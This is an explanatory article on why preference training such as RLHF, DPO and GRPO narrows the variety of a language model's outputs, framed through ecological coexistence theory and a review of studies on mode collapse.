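# Why preference optimization reduces the variety of a language model's outputs: an explanation from ecological coexistence theory

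## How preference training works and what losing variety means

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments of its outputs. People, or a second model fitted to people's choices, pick the better of several responses, and training then makes responses of that kind more probable. Most chat assistants go through some version of this process. It makes their answers more useful but also tends to make them more alike. When asked the same question many times, a model repeats itself more than it did before the training, and answers that only a minority of people favour can almost vanish. Researchers call this diversity collapse, or mode collapse. Community ecology, the study of species that live in the same place, has a theory of when competing species coexist and when one excludes the rest. The theory can be applied to training by treating kinds of response as the competitors.

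A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response to a given prompt. A model viewed as a distribution over responses is called a policy. Its probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others.

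Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as two possible answers, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The example is simple enough to follow through the whole process. The figures for the two drinks below are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

### Imitation

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous corpus, mostly web text. At each position, its parameters shift to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The best way to predict a varied corpus is to reproduce its variety. If half the writers who recommend a drink recommend coffee and half recommend tea, the best prediction is an even split. A model that gave all the probability to coffee would fail badly whenever the writer recommended tea.

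A pretrained model, or base model, continues text and does not yet answer requests. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Asked to recommend a drink, such a model would put much of its probability on text that doesn't recommend one.

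Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model with the same prediction loss on prompts paired with good answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 such prompts and about 40 contractors for this step of training InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose three-step recipe became standard. The model becomes less likely to ramble and more likely to recommend something. How often it recommends coffee or tea depends on what the contractors wrote, so if they chose each equally often, the model does too.

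Preference training is meant to remove some variety, because imitation gives a model an incentive to put probability on every human demonstration, including the bad ones. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

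### From comparisons to a reward

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) define reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as three connected processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the policy against that reward model.

The feedback usually consists of comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expert answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The disagreements presumably mix carelessness with real differences of taste, and knowing only which response won isn't enough to tell the two apart.

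Suppose that 60 of every 100 labelers pick coffee over tea. The policy has not changed yet and still suggests each drink half the time. The comparisons record how often labelers prefer an answer to its alternative, whereas the pretraining corpus recorded how often people write that answer.

The Bradley-Terry model turns wins into scores. It gives each response a number r, the reward, and assumes that

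$$P(\text{coffee beats tea}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{coffee}}}}{e^{r_{\text{coffee}}} + e^{r_{\text{tea}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{coffee}} - r_{\text{tea}})}}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that one response is preferred to the other. Odds of 60 to 40 give a difference of ln 1.5, about 0.41. In practice, the reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Fitting it means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

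That single number doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from indecision within each person. The gap is 0.41 whether sixty people always want coffee and forty always want tea, or a hundred people each want coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time. But in the first case alone, a policy that always says coffee never gives forty of the people the answer they want.

If training maximized only expected reward, tea would disappear from the model's answers. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring response, however narrow its lead. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51 to 49 split in preferences, where the optimum is still to give the majority's answer every time.

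RLHF therefore adds a brake. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The second term is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

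For the drinks the sums are short. Going from an even split to coffee alone raises the average reward by about 0.20, half of the 0.41 gap. The KL divergence of that move is ln 2, about 0.69. At β = 1 the move costs more than it earns. At β = 0.1 it costs 0.07 and pays for itself almost three times over. (The best policy stops short of pure coffee at any positive β, but it can stop very close.)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that the reward model makes errors, which a policy trained only to maximize the score may exploit. Stiennon and colleagues gave variety as a further reason, writing that the penalty deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", and Rafailov and colleagues made the same claim three years later. The standard objective therefore already includes a penalty meant to preserve variety, and an account of diversity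 collapse has to explain why that penalty can fail to preserve it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The KL-penalized objective ties every reward function to one best policy, and they ran that relation backwards. Up to a constant that cancels in any comparison, a response's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only probabilities:

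$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the response that won the comparison, y_l the one that lost, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each comparison pushes the winner up relative to the loser, and pushes hardest where the policy's implied rewards rank the pair the wrong way round. In the example, sixty comparisons pull toward coffee and forty toward tea. The pulls balance when the implied reward gap reaches 0.41, the same figure as before, and with a small β that gap corresponds to a split in probability far more lopsided than 60 to 40.

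### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of human judgment to score answers that can be checked automatically, as in mathematics or code. A correct answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Lambert dates the name to the Tülu 3 models of autumn 2024 and credits DeepSeek R1 with making the method popular.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G responses to one prompt and gives response i the advantage

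$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Responses that score above their group's average become more probable, and those below it less.

No program can check whether coffee is the right drink, but GRPO also works with scores from a reward model. Suppose five of eight responses say coffee and three say tea, and coffee's reward is 0.41 higher. Each coffee response then gets an advantage of about 0.8 and each tea response about −1.3. If the gap in reward were only 0.04, as a 51 to 49 split implies, the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the gap. When a group contains only two levels of reward, this division preserves which drink scores higher but not by how much. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the size of the gap does affect the advantages. If instead a checker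 only confirmed that each response named a drink, all eight would score 1, every advantage would be zero, and the update would favour neither drink.

The KL penalty is used less consistently in RLVR. GRPO's standard form includes it, but *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, found that it mainly hindered training because the policy was meant to move far from its starting point. Dropping the penalty can reduce variety, however. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, describes a run without the penalty (β = 0) in which the policy's entropy, a measure of spread, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps.

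Much of the evidence on lost variety comes from RLVR. Applying it to human preferences requires caution, because a model should stop giving wrong answers to a sum but not necessarily stop naming an unpopular drink. It is also hard to tell from a finished model which stage of training reduced its variety, because developers now combine several of these methods, often over many rounds.

### Three things called variety

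Variety within a prompt is how much one model's responses to the same prompt differ, such as how many different drinks it names when asked for a drink a hundred times. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended queries and measured their similarity using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses.

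Variety across prompts is how much a model's responses to different requests differ. A model that always answers "coffee" when asked for a drink and "soup" when asked for a meal has no variety in its answers to either request, but plenty across the two. The familiar complaint that everything a chatbot writes sounds the same is about a lack of variety across prompts. The online overview *Generative AI mode collapse* calls this style "ChatGPTese" and mentions models that steer unrhymed verse toward rhyme.

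Models can also resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the responses of different models, and in one case two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page word for word. They could not establish the cause but suggest shared training data or contamination with other models' output. Because of this similarity, asking several models may not recover an answer that one of them has lost.

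Coexistence theory applies mainly to variety among responses to the same prompt, because those responses compete directly for a fixed total of probability. Responses to different prompts do not share a total, although training on one prompt can affect responses to another. Models from different companies do not compete for probability at all.

Measuring variety, even for a single prompt, requires deciding which responses count as different. "I would suggest coffee" and "How about a coffee?" are worded differently but belong to the same response type, a group of responses that count as the same kind. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) therefore distinguishes the entropy of the next token, of whole responses, and of the answers extracted from those responses. A policy that always recommends coffee, but in a thousand different phrasings, has high response entropy and zero answer entropy.

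Embedding similarity errs in the other direction, by overstating how alike responses are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the earlier study passed that mark two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but much of the raw figure reflects the shared prompt. The researchers also used a language model to identify what time was compared to in 750 metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in less than a fifth, and many other comparisons were rarer still. The metaphors were concentrated on rivers, but the alternatives were scarce rather than absent, and ecologists distinguish sharply between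 a scarce species and an extinct one.

### When sameness is wanted

What should vary between outputs depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts prompts into eight categories by what should vary, five of which are shown here with the paper's examples.

| Prompt | What should vary |
| --- | --- |
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
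| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer, among correct ones |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method of solution, but not the answer |
| Tell me a riddle. | The creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's day gift? | The views or perspectives |

In a small study with 22 annotators, Jain and colleagues found that the judgments of language models given these categories correlated at 0.90 or higher with people's judgments of meaningful difference. A simple measure of vocabulary difference correlated at 0.63.

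Collapsing onto one answer is good when a question is factual and the answer is right, but when the question is about opinions, it removes information that someone may need. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one. The decision depends on whether customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so a model that always names the favourite cannot help. Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents have the same problem. In fiction, the harm is tedium, because everyone who asks for a story gets the same plot. Users can't see any of this in a single conversation, because one suggestion, such as coffee, can be perfectly good on its own. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as one reason the problem persists.

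Losing variety hurts performance on hard problems with checkable answers, and the loss can be calculated. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, half the problems in a set might be solvable only with algebra and half only with a drawing, with no way to tell in advance which is which. A policy that tries each method half the time has p = 0.5 on every problem, and ten attempts succeed 99.9% of the time. A policy that always uses algebra solves half the problems on the first attempt and no more after ten. Both policies have the same first-attempt accuracy, so training that rewards only that accuracy does not favor the policy that uses both methods.

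The drawings were as good as the algebra, and tea pleased forty people in a hundred, but such merits do not guarantee that a response type keeps its share of the probability. The same is true of a plant's place in a meadow, where every species uses the same light and soil. Ecologists have therefore had to ask what else determines why some competitors persist together while others vanish.

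## The ecological test for coexistence, applied to a model's responses

In ecology, two species coexist stably if each can recover after becoming rare. Two wildflower species may share a meadow for decades without coexisting stably, because one is slowly dwindling or couldn't recover after a bad winter. The leading theory of what makes recovery possible is largely the work of the ecologist Peter Chesson. Other ecologists later named it modern coexistence theory (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025, *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*). Its test for two competitors takes a few lines of algebra and also works on a language model's responses.

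### The test for two species

Call the wildflowers daisies (species 1) and buttercups (species 2). The Lotka-Volterra equations, which date from the 1920s, describe how fast each of them grows:

$$\frac{1}{N_1}\frac{dN_1}{dt} = b_1\,(1 - \alpha_{11}N_1 - \alpha_{12}N_2), \qquad \frac{1}{N_2}\frac{dN_2}{dt} = b_2\,(1 - \alpha_{21}N_1 - \alpha_{22}N_2)$$

N is a species' abundance, so the left-hand side is its growth per plant. In an empty meadow, that growth equals b. Plants already in the meadow slow it, and the competition coefficients α measure by how much. α₁₂ is the effect of a unit of buttercups on daisies, and α₁₁ that of a unit of daisies on daisies.

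Suppose buttercups have the meadow to themselves. They spread until their growth stops, which happens at an abundance of 1/α₂₂. Now scatter a few daisy seeds. The daisies are at first too scarce to crowd anything, including each other, so N₁ is effectively zero and N₂ stays at 1/α₂₂. Putting these values into the daisies' equation gives their invasion growth rate, the growth per plant of a rare species among established competitors:

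$$b_1\left(1 - \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{22}}\right)$$

Swapping the roles gives buttercups an invasion growth rate of b₂(1 − α₂₁/α₁₁), as Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019) show in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*. Daisies can therefore invade if buttercups hold daisies back less than they hold back other buttercups, and the same is true with the species reversed. When both rates are positive, which ecologists call mutual invasibility, neither species can eliminate the other. The growth rates b affect how fast the populations change but not which species survive.

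Chesson expressed the same condition through two other quantities, niche overlap ρ and the fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{21}}{\alpha_{11}} \cdot \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{22}}}, \qquad \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{21}/\alpha_{11}}{\alpha_{12}/\alpha_{22}}}$$

Niche overlap compares competition between the species with competition within them. Chesson's *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* explains niche overlap and κ, a species' overall strength, with a model of animal species that compete for food. Species with entirely different diets have an overlap of 0, and species that eat the same foods in the same proportions have an overlap of 1. A species' κ is the most food it could harvest minus the food it needs to maintain itself, with the difference divided by how sensitive its growth is to the food supply.

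Multiplying the definitions shows that α₂₁/α₁₁ equals ρ times κ₁/κ₂, and that α₁₂/α₂₂ equals ρ times κ₂/κ₁. Both invasion growth rates are therefore positive exactly when

$$\rho < \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} < \frac{1}{\rho}$$

If the overlap is 2/3, for example, one species can be up to 1.5 times as fit as the other without excluding it.

Two invented cases illustrate the condition. In both, each species has an effect of 1 on itself, and only the effects between species differ.

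| | α₁₂ = 0.5, α₂₁ = 0.8 | α₁₂ = 0.9, α₂₁ = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Niche overlap ρ | 0.63 | 0.995 |
| Fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Range that allows coexistence | 0.63 to 1.58 | 0.995 to 1.005 |
| Daisies' invasion growth rate | 0.5 b₁ | 0.1 b₁ |
| Buttercups' invasion growth rate | 0.2 b₂ | −0.1 b₂ |
| Outcome | Both persist | Only daisies persist |

Buttercups die out in the right-hand column, even though the two species are more evenly matched there. Buttercups overlap almost completely with daisies in that column, so the daisies' 11% fitness advantage is more than enough to exclude them. In the left-hand column, buttercups survive even though daisies have a 26% advantage, because daisies compete mainly with other daisies.

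In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, Chesson distinguishes two kinds of mechanism that favour coexistence. A stabilizing mechanism increases how much species limit themselves relative to how much they limit each other. Insects that eat only one kind of flower can do this, because they multiply when their flower is common and leave it alone when it is rare. An equalizing mechanism reduces the differences in average fitness between species. Sheep that prefer daisies might have this effect. If grazing removed the whole fitness difference in the right-hand column but left the overlap unchanged, both invasion growth rates would be positive, but only about 0.5% of b. If the overlap were exactly 1, both rates would be zero even with equal fitness. For this reason Chesson calls stabilizing mechanisms essential to stable coexistence.

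For two species that follow these equations, mutual invasibility is both necessary and sufficient for coexistence. The test is less conclusive in other systems. Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, point out that a species may fail to spread from low numbers but succeed from high ones, so two species can sometimes persist together without passing the test. Clark and colleagues use a stricter standard for coexistence, which requires the community to recover from any starting mix of species. By that standard, passing the test is necessary, but it is not sufficient in communities of more than two species.

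### From abundances to probabilities

In a policy, response types take the place of species, and a type's total probability takes the place of its relative abundance. Reward takes the place of fitness, in the sense of a growth rate. (It does not correspond to κ. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, warn that "fitness ratio" is a misleading name, because fitness usually means the growth rate of a rare type. They prefer "competitive advantage".)

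No published work appears to have applied the whole of coexistence theory to preference training, so applying its test here is an inference. But the equation required for the test is already in the machine-learning literature. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models training with a form of the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. The paper is mainly about reasoning, where the reward is correctness, but the mathematics is the same for a reward fitted to human preferences.

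The simplest objective is expected reward alone, with no KL penalty. If type i has probability p_i and reward r_i, the objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i\, r_i$$

Training moves the policy in the direction that raises J fastest. Which direction that is depends on how one measures the size of a change. Going from 1% to 2% doubles a type's share, while going from 50% to 51% barely alters it. The Shahshahani metric takes account of this by giving a small change u the squared length

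$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{p_i}$$

By this measure, the step from 1% to 2% contributes 50 times as much to the squared length as the step from 50% to 51%. For small changes, the squared length is about twice the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The steepest direction is therefore the one that gains the most reward for a given small divergence. Machine-learning researchers call this direction the natural gradient.

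Finding that direction takes two steps. The gradient is the change g that satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i\,u_i}{p_i} = \sum_i r_i\,u_i \quad \text{for every } u \text{ with } \sum_i u_i = 0$$

The changes u sum to zero because the total probability is fixed. The equation can hold for all of them only if g_i/p_i and r_i differ by the same constant c for every type, which means that g_i = p_i(r_i + c). The components of g must also sum to zero, and this makes c equal to minus the average reward, written r̄. A policy that follows the gradient therefore changes according to

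$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j\, r_j$$

This is the replicator equation. It holds for single responses, and for types of response if r_i is the average reward of the responses within the type.

The equation is an idealization, since real training adjusts a network's parameters rather than its probabilities. Ordinary gradient steps on a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, follow a different equation. Under that equation, a rare type facing one dominant competitor grows or shrinks more slowly the rarer it is.

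### Why plain expected reward protects no one's favourite

Suppose that nearly all of a policy's probability is on type j. The average reward is then almost exactly r_j, so a rare type i grows, per unit of its own probability, at the rate

$$r_i - r_j$$

If type i is dominant and type j is rare, type j's invasion growth rate is r_j − r_i by the same argument. The two rates always sum to zero, so they can't both be positive, and no choice of rewards passes the test of mutual invasibility.

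In the drinks example, where 60 of every 100 people preferred coffee, coffee's reward was 0.41 higher than tea's. Coffee therefore enters an all-tea policy at a rate of 0.41, and tea enters an all-coffee policy at −0.41. If preferences were split 51 to 49, the rates would be 0.04 and −0.04. Tea would decline more slowly, but becoming rare would still not reverse its decline. Narrowing the reward gap is a purely equalizing change. If the rewards were exactly equal, both rates would be zero, and nothing would restore tea after a chance loss.

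In the meadow, when daisies are common, they hold back other daisies more than they hold back buttercups. In the replicator equation, each type of response holds back all types equally, because the only term that depends on the current mix is the average reward, and the equation subtracts the same average from every type's reward. A recommendation of coffee earns the same reward whether the model recommends coffee one time in ten or nine times in ten.

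Ecologists call this competition for a single resource. In *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, Kang, Niu and Wang (2024) consider two consumers that live on one kind of food. The competition coefficients must then satisfy α₁₁/α₁₂ = α₂₁/α₂₂, so ρ = 1 and no range of fitness ratios allows coexistence. Clark and colleagues credit Levin with a more general rule that, in a large class of models, the number of species that coexist stably at equilibrium can't exceed the number of limiting factors. Under plain expected reward, the only limiting factor is the average reward, so only one type can persist stably.

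This rule often seems to fail in nature. Kang and colleagues mention a 1950s experiment in which two beetle species lived on the same flour for more than two years, and the hundreds of plankton species that share a few resources in open water. Ecologists have proposed many explanations, including changing conditions, patchy habitats and species that feed on each other's waste. Something besides average reward could likewise limit a policy's responses, but only if the objective or the training process supplies it.

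### The same question for other objectives

The test also applies to objectives that contain more than reward. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar define the fitness F_i of a response as the rate at which the objective rises when that response gains probability. In the replicator equation, F_i replaces r_i and average fitness replaces average reward. To test an objective, we let the policy settle without type i, add a trace of it, and check whether F_i is above the average. We then repeat this for each of the other types.

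For example, suppose that a type's fitness falls as its share rises:

$$F_i = r_i - c\,p_i$$

A very rare type loses almost nothing to the new term, while a type with all the probability loses c. The two invasion growth rates become r_i − r_j + c and r_j − r_i + c, which are both positive when c is larger than the gap in reward. With c = 1 and a gap of 0.41, tea enters an all-coffee policy at a rate of 0.59, and the policy settles at about 70% coffee and 30% tea. With c = 0.2, the term still helps tea but is too weak to offset the gap, so tea's rate is −0.21 and it disappears.

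The average of the two invasion growth rates is c, whatever the rewards are. For plain expected reward, the average is always zero. Chesson's theory for larger communities measures stabilization with the same kind of average, after scaling each species' rate by its sensitivity to competition. Song and colleagues prove that this measure is not interchangeable with 1 − ρ, the two-species measure of stabilization, although both measures agree on whether two species coexist.

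### Whether stabilizing and equalizing effects are separate

Song and colleagues argue that one can rarely adjust stabilizing or equalizing mechanisms without changing the other, although the division into two kinds suggests otherwise. In one of their examples, foods vary along a line and are most plentiful at its midpoint, and each species has a favourite position on the line. Moving a species' favourite position changes both its overlap with its competitor and how much food it can get.

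Suppose two identical species both prefer food 0.5 units to the right of the midpoint, and the breadth of their diets and the spread of the food supply are both 1. If one species shifts to 0.4, the formulas give an overlap of 0.9975, down from 1. That would allow coexistence if fitness stayed equal. But the species that moved now has more food, and the other's fitness ratio falls to 0.978, well outside the permitted range, so it dies out. It would survive if its competitor moved to −0.2, on the other side of the midpoint, where the overlap is 0.885 and the fitness ratio 0.949. In general, a small shift changes the fitness ratio in proportion to its size but the overlap only in proportion to the square of its size, so a slight difference usually hinders coexistence more than it helps.

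Field conditions can also change both niche differences and fitness ratios. In the model from *Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence*, they do this by altering how soil microbes affect plants.

Johnson and Hastings accept the analysis but not the conclusion that it undermines the framework. They reply that scientific abstractions can be useful even when they depend on each other, as ecology and evolution do, and that ecologists have long known that ρ and κ₁/κ₂ depend on the same competition coefficients. Their own objections are that the two-species framework has no simple extension to three or more species and that it works only in models resembling Lotka-Volterra. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, take a position in between. They find the two concepts useful when applied carefully, but say that ecologists have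 often used them to justify false claims, such as the claim that the theory proves arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably.

The reply justifies keeping the terms "stabilizing" and "equalizing", but Song and colleagues are right that they are a poor guide to intervention. A change to a training objective may well alter both the gap between types and how strongly each type limits itself. It is safer to calculate the invasion growth rates before describing the change as stabilizing or equalizing.

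### Where a policy differs from a meadow

The probabilities of a model's responses always sum to one, whereas the total number of plants in a meadow can vary. In the case where both flowers persisted, they settled at abundances of 5/6 and 1/3, which add up to more than either species reaches alone. Two species with no resources in common might not affect each other at all, but any increase in one response type's probability has to come from the others. Because the total is fixed, only differences in reward matter, and adding ten points to every response's reward changes nothing. A policy in which every response is bad still has a total probability of one, whereas a plant that can't replace itself dies out even with no competitors.

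The "species" of response also depend on who sorts them, but under plain expected reward the sorting doesn't change the main result. A type's average reward can rise as its better responses displace its worse ones. But once a dominant type has settled, it consists only of its best responses, and a rare type's average can't exceed the reward of its own best response. The two invasion growth rates then sum to zero or less, so they still can't both be positive.

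When an objective takes account of rarity, the way responses are sorted into types determines what variety it preserves. Suppose that the term c·p_i above, with c = 1, treats every wording as a separate type. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred ways of recommending coffee pays a penalty of only 0.01 on each. Tea's invasion growth rate is then about −0.40, so the objective would preserve many phrasings but only one drink. If all recommendations of coffee count as one type, tea's rate is 0.59.

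Finally, an ecologist has to measure a meadow's competition coefficients, but developers choose the training rewards and anything they add to them. If a response type fails the invasion test, they can change the objective so that it passes. They need another basis for deciding whether to do so, because the test doesn't distinguish a minority's favourite drink from a wrong answer to a sum.

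## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

Training can make a model's wording more varied while making its ideas more alike, so estimates of how much variety is lost, and at which stage, depend on the measure.

### Four measures of variety

Token entropy is a model's average uncertainty about the next token. Most tokens affect the wording of a response rather than its substance, so token entropy can stay high when a whole strategy disappears. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten tokens. The first token chooses the method, algebra or a drawing, and each of the other nine chooses between two equally likely wordings. If the model uses each method half the time, every token has an entropy of one bit. If training then makes it choose algebra 99% of the time, the first token's entropy drops to 0.08 bits, but the average is still 0.91. If training also adds a third equally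 likely wording at each step, the average rises to 1.43, even though the model almost never uses a drawing.

Embedding spread is one minus the average similarity between the responses' embeddings. It reflects differences in meaning more than wording, but it is lower when the responses share a prompt.

A third measure is the number of distinct correct answers in a set of samples. This number rises with accuracy, which can hide a loss of variety. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and uses two methods equally often when it succeeds. Eight attempts produce 1.1 distinct correct methods on average. If training raises its accuracy to 95%, but 80% of its correct answers now use the same method, eight attempts produce 1.8 distinct correct methods on average, even though the correct answers are less evenly split between the two.

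The effective number of types avoids this problem if one calculates it from the correct answers alone. In the example it falls from 2 to about 1.5. Ecologists have a whole family of such measures, called Hill numbers after M. O. Hill, who described them in 1973:

$${}^{q}D = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Rare types count for less as the order q increases. At order 0, the formula gives the number of types. As q approaches 1, it approaches the exponential of the entropy. At order 2, it gives 1 divided by the sum of squared shares. For a model that recommends coffee 97% of the time and tea, water and juice 1% each, the three values are 4, 1.18 and 1.06.

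d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use order 2, which has a simple interpretation: the sum of squared shares is the chance that two independent responses are of the same type. They caution that the measure shows how concentrated the answers are, not whether the alternatives have gone extinct. It also can't show whether a rare type is recovering or still shrinking, which is what the invasion test is about.

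### A collapse blamed on the wrong method

Some of the early suspicion of RLHF rested on a mistake. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described odd behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, the model strongly favoured 97. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", but Conjecture then learned that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly, rather than training it with RLHF.

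A follow-up from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97, and on some prompts its next-token entropy was higher than the base model's. The post found no strong argument for expecting RLHF to cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

Commenters disagreed. One reported that text-davinci-003 kept producing greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 switched topics and forms easily. The same commenter objected to next-token entropy as a measure, because a model may have many options at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. The objection is sound, and the follow-up tested only a handful of prompts, so it doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety. The correction to the first post matters more, because it means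 a model can become very repetitive without any reinforcement learning.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then sampled 16 summaries per post from each version, for 500 posts.

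Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF, both in embedding spread and in the number of distinct word sequences. A third measure, which uses a classifier to check whether responses contradict or imply one another, did not change meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but only slightly. The reward model alone could not explain this loss of variety across posts, because when Kirk and colleagues took 16 samples from the supervised model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, variety across posts was at least as high as before.

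They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. Instead, variety among the outputs for a single prompt fell further, and they did not establish why.

This is good evidence that RLHF on human preferences can reduce variety, but it comes from one task with short outputs. In early experiments on following general instructions, the team saw no meaningful difference, possibly because their measures suit short texts better. The comparison also starts from a fine-tuned model, so it leaves out any variety already lost in supervised fine-tuning. Which stage reduces variety more may also depend on how variety is measured. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) found that supervised and reward-based steps affect token-level variety and variety of whole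 outputs differently.

### One model family, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used Olmo 3 to find where the losses occur. Olmo 3 is an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. The researchers tested 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to fiction, with 16 responses per prompt.

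The copies belong to three lineages that share a base model. The Think lineage was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers by two reasoning models, and the Instruct lineage was trained on a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in embedding spread as a percentage of the base model's spread, averaged over the tasks.

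| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Spread remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. The developers began Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the Think model after its own supervised stage, so training on broader data raised the spread from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues credit the variety of sources for this increase, but acknowledge that retraining an already collapsed model may have effects of its own.

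The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety partly because they remained much like the base model. They correctly answered between 50% and 61% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Averages over tasks hide large differences. Reinforcement learning removed only 5% of the base spread from Instruct on average, but 37% on GSM8K.

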